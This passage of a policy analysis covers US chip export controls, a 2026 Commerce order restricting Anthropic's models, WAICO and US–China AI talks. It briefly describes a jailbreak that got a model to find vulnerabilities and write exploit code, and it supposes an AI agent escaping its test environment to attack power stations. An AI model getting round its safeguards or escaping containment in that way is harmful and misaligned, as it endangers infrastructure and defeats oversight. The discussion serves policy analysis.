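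Under the November rule, companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence for advanced chips. According to WilmerHale, a recipient headquartered in the United States is exempt if its supplier reports the shipments each month. An Indonesian cloud company could therefore be waiting for a licence while an American competitor in the same country is already building. BIS says these five countries present a higher risk that chips will end up in China, and Singapore and Malaysia are themselves investigating suspicious shipments. The US government can also punish American companies more easily than foreign ones if they cheat. But the exemption gives American firms a commercial advantage whatever its purpose.

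The controls lack most of the five signs of a protective limit, which suggests that they serve American advantage. They do not bind the United States itself. Foreign data centres have to identify their customers, but nobody outside the United States can inspect what American companies do with their chips. BIS sets the limits, grants the exceptions and judges violations. In 2022 it promised to replace its unilateral control if a multilateral export regime adopted a control of its own, but suppliers would still be making the rule.

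The controls also give China no route to parity. Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI* quotes Bessent as saying in November 2025 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China once they were two, three or four places below the top of the company's range. On those terms, China would always be buying older chips, however responsibly it behaved.

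The remaining sign, sacrifice, is ambiguous because American chip companies would lose sales whether the aim was safety or dominance. The fees of 15% and 25% further weaken the evidence of a safety aim, because Nvidia's payments to the US Treasury do not make a chip less useful to the Chinese army. Officials could answer that they charge fees only for chips they consider safe enough to sell.

Amodei could accept nearly all of this, because he argues that the American lead protects people. The five signs show that other countries could not stop the United States if it used a large lead badly, but they cannot show whether it would.

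### What the controls have achieved

Epoch's count of Chinese-owned chips, about one in eighteen, leaves out the ones China rents. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips (*US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, The Business Times, 2026). If the forecast is right, almost 40% of the total would have come through routes the United States is trying to close. How much China loses depends on enforcement and on how much it can replace with smuggled chips or its own.

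Chip smuggling is hard to measure. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to tell whether enforcement was nearly working or mostly failing.

China's own production of AI chips was small in 2025. In June of that year, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 in 2025. By May 2026, his bureau had approved the sale of more than four times as many American chips to companies with Chinese ties. The Chinese government has since pushed companies towards domestic suppliers. According to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026), new data centres with any state funding may use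 only Chinese AI chips, and chipmakers adding capacity must use at least 50% Chinese equipment. Investors expected the November rule to help these suppliers. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose as much as 9% the next day, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell more than 6%.

Chinese models are only a little behind the best American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, points to a Chinese model released in June 2026 that may match Anthropic's Mythos at cybersecurity and was reportedly trained on Chinese chips. If both claims are true, China can now get close to the frontier in at least one important area without Nvidia's chips.

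It is hard to know how large the gap would be without the controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that the controls do slow Chinese companies down. The controls may also limit how many people can use Chinese models more than they limit the quality of the best one, because a company can save its chips for one important training run. The seven-month gap is still much shorter than the few years of safety margin that defenders of the controls hope for.

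### Rare earths

China can restrict exports too, as the largest producer of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. Free Malaysia Today's *Bessent says US hopes to seal rare earths deal with China* (2025) reports that China began requiring export licences for some rare earths in April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs. American carmakers ran short within weeks, and analysts quoted in NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* say this helped bring Trump into negotiations.

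The link to technology controls became clearer that autumn. In late September BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its controls and increased scrutiny of buyers in the chip industry. It also announced that foreign producers using Chinese materials would have to comply. This closely resembled the American method, which covers foreign chips made with American technology.

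Three weeks later the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and China suspended its licensing in exchange, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspended For One Year Following U.S.-China* (2025). China's suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, so China may let the suspension lapse.

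China's own export controls on rare earths make it harder for China to object to coercion in principle, and it has also used them against Japan in a dispute unrelated to AI chips. But these controls are less of an answer to the complaint of a country like Indonesia, which now depends on the United States for chips and China for magnets.

### Could the controls buy a mutual limit?

In May 2026, Bessent said the Chinese government wanted to discuss guardrails for AI because of the American lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that the export controls upset China's leaders more than almost anything else, except perhaps Taiwan. If China wants chips badly enough, the United States could offer them in return for a cap on training that bound both countries.

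Chips would also suit a cautious exchange because a supplier could deliver them every month for as long as inspectors had access to the data centres. If the arrangement broke down, each side would lose only the latest instalment, whereas the uranium survey in the Baruch Plan could not be undone. Checks on who uses American chips would also give governments some of the information they need to enforce a cap.

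But a lead can make the leader less interested in a deal, as in the earlier race example. If the controls work, they give China more reason to sign one and the United States less.

The controls may also make a limit harder to verify. Inspectors could track chips fairly easily while nearly all of them came from Nvidia and TSMC. Each restriction gives China another reason to build a separate supply chain, whose output outsiders would struggle to count. As China makes more of its own chips, the offer of American ones loses value, and China's reluctance to take the H200 suggests that this has already begun.

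China might also doubt an American promise. The United States blocked the H20 and then allowed it, and approved the H200 before tightening the rules on renting. If the Chinese government closed data centres in return for chips, the next scandal in Washington could stop the deliveries.

So far the United States has traded its controls for things other than limits on AI. Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025) reports that Bessent denied any exchange of chips for rare earths in June 2025, but the October truce openly exchanged a technology control for minerals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later told Congress that the suspended ownership rule was "part of the balance of that full trade agreement", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. The controls are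 evidently negotiable, but the United States cannot reuse a concession it made for minerals to get a limit on AI.

Trump and Xi Jinping still met three days after BIS released the November rule and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. A cap on training would require much more of both governments. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. While that remains American policy, China cannot obtain a mutual limit by offering to pay more for chips.

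## The American order of June 2026 on foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two finished AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American chip controls mainly target China, but this order covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. The department lifted the order after eighteen days, but by then America's allies had seen how quickly they could lose access to the best American models.

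### From release to restoration

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards that stop it from helping with cyberattacks, so the company offered it to the public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and the company made it available only to a small number of organisations for defending software against attack. They belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic had been sharing an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April.

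Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government heard about this and sent its letter three days after the release. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times.

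| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for any foreign national, and Anthropic shuts both models down | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organisations from the rule on Mythos 5 | No customers | More than 100 American companies and agencies |
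| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | The public, from 1 July | A set of American organisations, with other partners to follow |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments from his letter: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke these commitments.

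Anthropic made more detailed promises. It said it would give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also causes Fable to refuse more harmless requests from programmers than before.

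Foreign and American organisations still did not have equal access after the controls ended. Anyone could use Fable again, but Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos.

### Why the order covered Anthropic's own staff

Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". This makes sense for the design of a jet engine, because an engineer can learn it in Ohio and use it abroad. Lutnick's letter applied the same principle to Fable and Mythos, so a French researcher at Anthropic's headquarters needed a government licence to use a model she might have helped to build.

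The rule could also hinder safety work. If any of the people best able to repair Fable's safeguards were foreign, the order denied them access to the model. Anthropic noted on the day of the order that Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards before the release. The institute would also have needed a licence.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. The order favoured Americans, but for two weeks its unintended effect was to treat all customers alike.

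The order also rested on a new claim by the Commerce Department, that letting someone use a model counts as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The department can put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

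It is unclear what leaves the country when a user in Kenya asks Fable a question. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the model stays in the United States while people around the world use its capabilities. The strongest reason to control the model's answers is probably distillation, in which a developer trains a model on large numbers of answers from a better one. A rival could gain a lot this way, but only by asking far more questions than an ordinary customer does.

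Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, was more concerned about the method. A normal regulation goes through a public process in which the people it affects can comment. When a department acts by letter instead, each decision sets a precedent, and together the precedents can work like a rule that nobody has debated.

The letter of 26 June replaced the nationality test with a list of employers. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the exemption covered the listed organisations and their foreign staff, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. A French engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos, but one at a French bank could not. This was a more sensible way to judge risk, because an employer can supervise its staff and lose its access if they misuse it. It also made the American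 advantage more obvious, since the listed organisations were all in the United States.

### What the government feared

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had revealed nothing dangerous. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the demonstration code. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from using an American model for something a Chinese model could already do.

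Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but others could check it because many of the models were already available. The company reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. Hoefer mentions a security researcher who had seen the Amazon work and considered it defensive research rather than a jailbreak.

A short pause to investigate would still be a reasonable precaution. Officials could not know on 12 June how much more the technique might unlock, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But a jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, so concern about jailbreaks does not explain why the government restricted only foreigners.

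Fear of China explains that better. Semafor reports that American officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Another report suggested that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer cautions that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

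The dispute's outcome supports both explanations. The new classifier dealt with the jailbreak but would not stop a trusted partner from passing its access to China. However, the letter of 26 June mentioned that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials were probably worried about both, and the jailbreak may have prompted them to act on an existing concern about diversion.

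A published standard would make such decisions easier to judge. Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others could find it

Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first two. The obvious weakness is that companies selling the models would write the standard for when a government should interfere with them. But even an imperfect standard would have required the Commerce Department to say which of the four it was worried about.

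### The allies and the "trusted partners" scheme

The shutdown affected organisations that had nothing to do with the dispute. According to The State of AI, companies in finance, healthcare and infrastructure lost the models overnight. Axios reports that the loss hurt allies' cyber capabilities. The order also barred Australia's security agencies from working with Mythos, although Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance through which America shares some of its most sensitive secrets.

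The G7 leaders met in the French resort of Evian three days after the letter. Delegates raised a possible exemption with Lutnick at the opening dinner. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* describes a scheme that would let a limited number of "trusted partners" use the restricted models. The partners could be countries or companies. A small French hospital might have qualified automatically if France were a partner, but it would have needed its own place on the list if the partners were companies. A list of countries would also have resembled a supplier club that admitted allies and excluded everyone else.

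Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was conciliatory, saying it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models and praising American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly, the Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports. Her technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was more critical and asked Washington to avoid "discriminatory" steps against its partners, according to AI Directory's summary of Financial Times reporting. Before the summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, The State of AI reports.

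The scheme does not appear to have become a formal agreement by late 2026. The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June used the phrase "trusted partners", but for a list of American organisations. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that in early July the European Commission was still asking Anthropic for access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. In mid-November the American congresswoman Lori Trahan was still arguing that Australia and the other Five Eyes countries should get priority access, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

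Allies had to ask for access case by case, which favors the country that decides. A formal scheme would have given them some protection if it had set out who qualified and how a partner could lose its place. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process, so that countries apply similar standards together rather than have them imposed.

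Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and said that Europe needed its own AI. Whether it does depends on how much a cut-off would cost and how often one is likely to happen. Suppose a European bank gains $10 million a year by using the best American model instead of a weaker one that it runs itself, and a sudden cut-off would cost it $50 million. The American model is worth using only if the bank expects a cut-off less than once every five years.

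Now suppose the bank spends $2 million a year to keep the weaker model ready as a backup, which reduces the cost of a cut-off to $15 million. The American model would then be worthwhile even if the bank lost it every other year. So for many ordinary uses, allies may need a decent substitute more than they need a frontier model of their own. A substitute works less well for defending a power grid, where a weaker model might miss a flaw that an attacker with a better model finds.

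Governments have begun to prepare for both possibilities. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and build around it where they couldn't. In October, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that the two countries would share information about the risks of frontier models and explore testing them together. This cooperation could help the two countries judge American claims about danger, though they would still need access to the models for any testing.

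### Who chooses the first customers

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the same day Commerce approved its list for Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Semafor describes them as approved by the government. In its announcement, quoted by Mondaq, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

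OpenAI complied but objected. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company thought was "optimal". Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default. OpenAI already limited access to its cybersecurity model through a programme called Daybreak, so its objection was to who should decide on restrictions rather than to all restrictions.

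Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves which companies and agencies could use their most powerful models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relaying CNBC's reporting, says they often included major business customers. Anthropic's stated purpose for Glasswing was to secure the world's most critical software. That explains why it admitted banks, technology companies and cloud providers, but a large bank is also a valuable customer. A water company in Peru might protect equally critical systems but bring Anthropic much less business.

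The companies' choices had also left allies out before the government intervened. According to Reuters, no European bank had access to Mythos by mid-June. But Anthropic's plans were more open to foreigners than the government's first list, which was entirely American. The company had planned to admit 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

Neither approach gives much recourse to an organisation that is turned away. A private company can generally choose its customers, so a bank that Anthropic rejects can do little except ask again. An American bank left off a government list could at least complain to Congress, but a Kenyan bank would need its own government to take up the matter with Washington.

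Governments have one clear advantage in choosing partners. An intelligence agency may know that a telecommunications company has hidden ties to a foreign army, which an AI developer could easily miss. This is a good reason to let officials warn developers about particular customers, but a weaker one for letting them choose all the partners, because developers know more about which organisations could use the model well.

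President Trump had already created a formal procedure in an executive order of 2 June. WSGR Data Advisor describes the procedure as voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get it, and choose those partners together with the government. But the order sets no standard for which models count, and the evidence is classified, so a developer has little basis for challenging the decision.

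The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". A White House official told CNBC in July that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. That may be true in a narrow legal sense, but a company that had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models would find it hard to refuse a request. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

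Anthropic drew a different lesson from the events of June and called for regulation that is "applied equally across frontier model developers". This would prevent the government from shutting down one company while only making a request of another. But it would not give foreign users any rights, because a law could treat Anthropic and OpenAI alike and still let American officials decide which countries may use their models.

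### Would China do the same?

China has reportedly studied limits on the overseas use of its own models. If it adopts them, defenders of open access could cite them as an example of one country's restrictions encouraging another's. China's 2025 rules on rare earths, which closely resembled the American rules on foreign chips, are a precedent. But the study is weak evidence of imitation, because China has its own reasons to protect valuable technology. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese officials had begun the work after the June order, or if they offered to drop the limits when the United States dropped its own.

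Such limits would also be harder for China to apply. Several of its leading developers publish their models' weights, which nobody can withdraw after release, so China could restrict only future models or those that run on Chinese servers. The American framework has a similar gap. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it does not restrict open models after release and relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have less reason to seek.

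A company in Indonesia that lost access to Fable could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, and neither the American nor the Chinese government could switch it off. American restrictions may therefore help Chinese developers win customers, which gives China a reason to keep publishing models instead of copying the restrictions. If both countries closed their best models to foreigners, the rules might look equal between them, but Indonesia would lose access to both countries' best models.

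### Safety or dominance?

The order shut down one of the best American models for hundreds of millions of people, which is good evidence that officials were worried about security. A government that only wanted American companies to dominate would have had little reason to do this. Brookings argues that the order undermined the administration's own strategy of spreading American AI around the world. The order also gave every foreign government a reason to look for another supplier, while a dominant supplier usually wants its customers to feel safe depending on it.

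The order's short duration also suggests that the aim was not to keep foreigners permanently behind. The department restored public access to Fable once Anthropic had fixed the problem and made its promises. Officials could instead have left the order in place for foreigners and given Anthropic time to build a nationality check.

But the security in question was mainly American. When officials began restoring Mythos, they started with American organisations, although attackers could also use flaws in a German bank's software to harm its American partners. A Commerce spokesman said officials had worked to keep America the global leader in AI while protecting its security, and Lutnick said that approving Fable would strengthen American leadership. These statements show that the officials saw no conflict between safety and advantage, though they don't show that the security concern was false.

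Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes a third explanation, that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding for almost a year over safeguards on military uses of its models. This has some support, because Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties and OpenAI received a request. But the government had more time to ask OpenAI, which had yet to release GPT-5.6, whereas Fable was already on the market when officials learned of the jailbreak. OpenAI also faced limits, so a grudge against Anthropic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

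The strongest evidence against a pure safety motive is the administration's treatment of Britain's AI Security Institute, a close ally's government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that the administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and reversed this in October. Keeping models from the institute might slightly reduce the risk of a leak, but it also removes an independent check on whether they are safe.

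On the evidence, the order looks more like a hasty response to a security scare than a plan for dominance, but other countries still have reason to object to how much power it left with Washington. The Commerce Department can restrict the models again without publishing its evidence, and foreign users have no say in the decision. A rule based on safety alone would name the dangerous capability and apply the same test to American and foreign companies. Under such a rule, officials who feared Chinese spies could still refuse particular customers, but they would have to give allies a reason and a way to answer it.

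## The World AI Cooperation Organization, the UN bodies and the US–China dialogue

On 16 July 2026, a month after the American order on Anthropic's models, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United Nations had already set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI, and in September the American and Chinese governments announced their own dialogue. WAICO and the UN bodies give many more countries a voice than American export controls do, but neither they nor the US–China dialogue limits what anyone may train or sell.

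| Body | Who takes part | How it decides | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 signatories, open to every state | One vote each, by consensus or else by two thirds | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | It writes reports and cannot make rules | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | It is a place for discussion | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | Nothing in writing |

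### Who has joined WAICO

The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, China put the total at 38.

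No member of the G7 or the European Union has signed the agreement. Bangladesh chose to be an observer and Singapore was still considering an invitation, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), a column in the newspaper Kommersant by Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS countries.

Signatories must still ratify the agreement. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily (2026), making China the first country to do so. The Russian government accepted it later that month, but many other signatories had not finished ratifying. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date both the agreement and the Russian decree take effect, so it is unclear whether WAICO legally existed by the end of the month.

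Kazakhstan may be the first country to face consequences for joining WAICO. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology coalition, and then it became a founding member of WAICO. The WAICO agreement allows countries to belong to both, but Sytnik reports that the American government has drafted a warning that countries joining the rival Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica. If it carries out the threat, Kazakhstan will have to choose between the two groups.

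### One vote each, and who pays

Each member has one vote in WAICO's council. If all 38 signatories joined and voted, a disputed proposal would need 26 votes and any 13 members could block it, so China could not pass or block one alone. This procedure is more equal than the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which includes two vetoes.

Some suspect that China will have influence in WAICO beyond its vote. WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai, and its only permanent bodies are the council and a secretariat. Members must consider regional balance when they choose the council's chair and form the secretariat, but the agreement sets no fixed rotation. Sytnik points out that equal votes do not guarantee an equal part in preparing decisions. WAICO also intends to help align technical standards, but it has no permanent body of independent scientists. A government with few AI specialists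 may therefore have to rely on the secretariat, or on China, to judge a proposed standard.

Funding could matter even more. Members pay annual dues, and WAICO can also accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves. The agreement does not cap any donor's share or require a public list of gifts. If each of the 38 members paid $100,000 a year and China gave another $20 million, China would supply about 84% of the budget while holding one vote in 38. The council could refuse the money, but members that had joined for the training courses it funded would have little reason to.

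But a host and main donor doesn't always get its way. The United States hosts the UN's headquarters and has historically been its largest contributor, but it lost the vote on the UN's AI panel. WAICO has also barely started. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO's leadership and governance as still unsettled after the signing. A contributor to a discussion by CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, calls China's bid to lead AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

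### Xi's case for shared access

Xi Jinping presents WAICO as a response to the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and said the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table". In his speech, Xi urged countries to embrace open-source AI and objected to "overstretching" national security, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* adds that he openly criticised American limits on advanced chip exports.

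This kind of equality means equal access to the benefits of AI, which most countries can reasonably want. Senegal, one of the founders, gains little from a right to train frontier models because it could not afford to train them, but it could gain a lot from a good model that its hospitals can run themselves. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, ranked third on one index, behind two Anthropic models, and costs much less to run than the leading American models. AI Central also cites a study that compared WAICO with fifteen existing AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or Western-allied ones put development at the centre of its work.

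China's specific offers are more modest. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places for AI training and research over five years. Even if the other 37 signatories received all of them, each would get an average of about 27 places a year. He also promised to bring a Chinese weather-forecasting system to 30 countries.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI among WAICO's objectives, and Sytnik describes its planned work as coordinating standards, training specialists, running joint projects and matching supply with demand. None of this gives members a right to Chinese technology. A Chinese developer could take part in all of this work and still stop publishing its models' weights. Under a firmer promise, members might, for example, have to give a year's notice before cutting off a service that other members' hospitals use.

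A Chinese research institute contrasts WAICO's open, inclusive approach with an American one based on export controls and small blocs, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. But this compares a Chinese forum with American rules, and China has export rules too, such as its controls on rare earths.

Expansión's *WAICO* (2026) raises two further worries. Poorer countries may welcome the money that Chinese-led bodies often provide without political conditions, but it can leave them dependent on Chinese technology and finance. These bodies also put state sovereignty above other principles, which leaves less room for international supervision. That would be a serious obstacle if WAICO ever tried to limit AI, because governments would have to let inspectors into their data centres.

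### The UN panel and the American objection

The General Assembly created the UN's two AI bodies by a resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They publish a yearly report summarizing existing research on AI's capabilities and risks, without telling governments which policies to adopt. All UN members can discuss the report and their own policies at the second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution set the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

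LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the panel in February 2026 by an overwhelming majority, over strong objections from the United States. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI, but the panel cannot regulate anything.

A stronger version of the objection is that scientific reports influence later rules. If the panel found that models above a certain size were dangerous, governments that wanted a cap would cite it, and the United States would look reckless if it refused. American companies would also bear much of the cost, yet the United States has only one vote in the Assembly, the same as a country with no AI industry. Still, this is a reason to make sure the panel's science is good, and a government that stays away has less chance of correcting a bad report.

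The broader American retreat from the UN may also help China. Bloomberg's *China Pushes to Fill Trump’s Void Across Range of UN Activities* reports that Trump has withheld millions of dollars in dues and left dozens of agencies, while the number of Chinese staff in the UN system has risen by a third since before the pandemic, to 1,641. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, has warned that an American withdrawal could result in a "UN Beijing".

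China has only 39 of the more than 1,300 full-time professionals at the International Atomic Energy Agency, about 3%, though diplomats told Bloomberg that recent appointments to important posts had strengthened its position. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said his country does not claim to be more powerful than others there and sees itself as an equal.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, and their governments described the result differently. On 25 September, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a term it said both countries had agreed to, and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. In a statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Reuters reported, although it also said it valued Washington's use of the other name.

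The names suggest different agendas. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, so a dialogue about it would probably focus on dangers that both countries face. A dialogue about AI in general leaves China more room to bring up chip controls. This may be reading too much into a title, but the two governments would need to agree on the subject of the talks before they could write a common limit.

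The incident channel could be useful even without a limit. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped its test environment and began attacking Chinese power stations. Chinese officials might think this was a deliberate attack by the US government. If US officials called early, they could explain what had happened and help China stop the agent. But the channel would work only if the US government knew about the escape, was willing to admit it and could persuade China that it was telling the truth.

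After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two governments had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. This understanding is the closest they have come to a mutual restriction. It applies equally to both countries, but it does not appear in any joint written statement. It is also broader than the principle Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

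The word "involved" could mean very different things. An officer who checks each target before a drone fires is involved, and so is one who switches on a fleet of drones in the morning and lets them choose targets all day. Neither army would have to change much under the looser reading. Under the stricter one, a country that thought its rival was cheating might fear that its own drones would react too slowly.

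Checking compliance would be extremely hard under either reading. Inspectors would need to see how the software passed decisions to commanders, which an army would want to hide from its main rival. The understanding may still be worth having, because officers in both countries can cite it when someone proposes removing human approval. But it is not evidence that the two governments are ready to accept a cap on training.

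### Does sharing information lead to limits?

Critics can object that WAICO and the UN bodies attracted so many countries only because they require so little. WAICO's rapid growth supports this, since 37 countries signed in about two weeks. A treaty with inspections would have taken much longer, and some of those countries would probably have refused to sign.

But leaving out limits has not brought in the United States, the country whose participation matters most. It opposed the UN panel, which binds nobody, and has not joined WAICO. Strong rules can also have wide membership. Almost every country accepted the Montreal Protocol's binding limits, which came with help for poorer countries.

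The Montreal Protocol also supports the best reply to the critics, which is that governments often share information before they accept limits. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but did not agree to cut any particular chemical. The Protocol followed two years later. Keohane argues that regimes are most valuable for the information they supply. This helps explain why sharing information first can work, since governments that trust the same facts have less to argue about.

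Even so, the Vienna Convention was a better start towards limits than WAICO. Its members had joined to protect the ozone layer, and it set out a procedure for adding binding protocols. WAICO's members have mostly joined to get more AI. They might support rules against fraud or unsafe medical software, but they would have less reason to support a cap on frontier training, which would restrict the Chinese developers whose models they hope to use. The UN panel is closer to the Vienna Convention, since it at least studies the risks.

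The International Atomic Energy Agency is a more hopeful precedent for WAICO. Governments founded it in 1957 largely to spread civilian nuclear technology, and it later became the inspector for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An organisation that promotes a technology can therefore end up policing it too. But the agency's founding statute already let it inspect projects it assisted. WAICO could similarly attach conditions to its help. A country that received computing power through a joint project might, for example, have to let inspectors check that nobody used it for cyberattacks.

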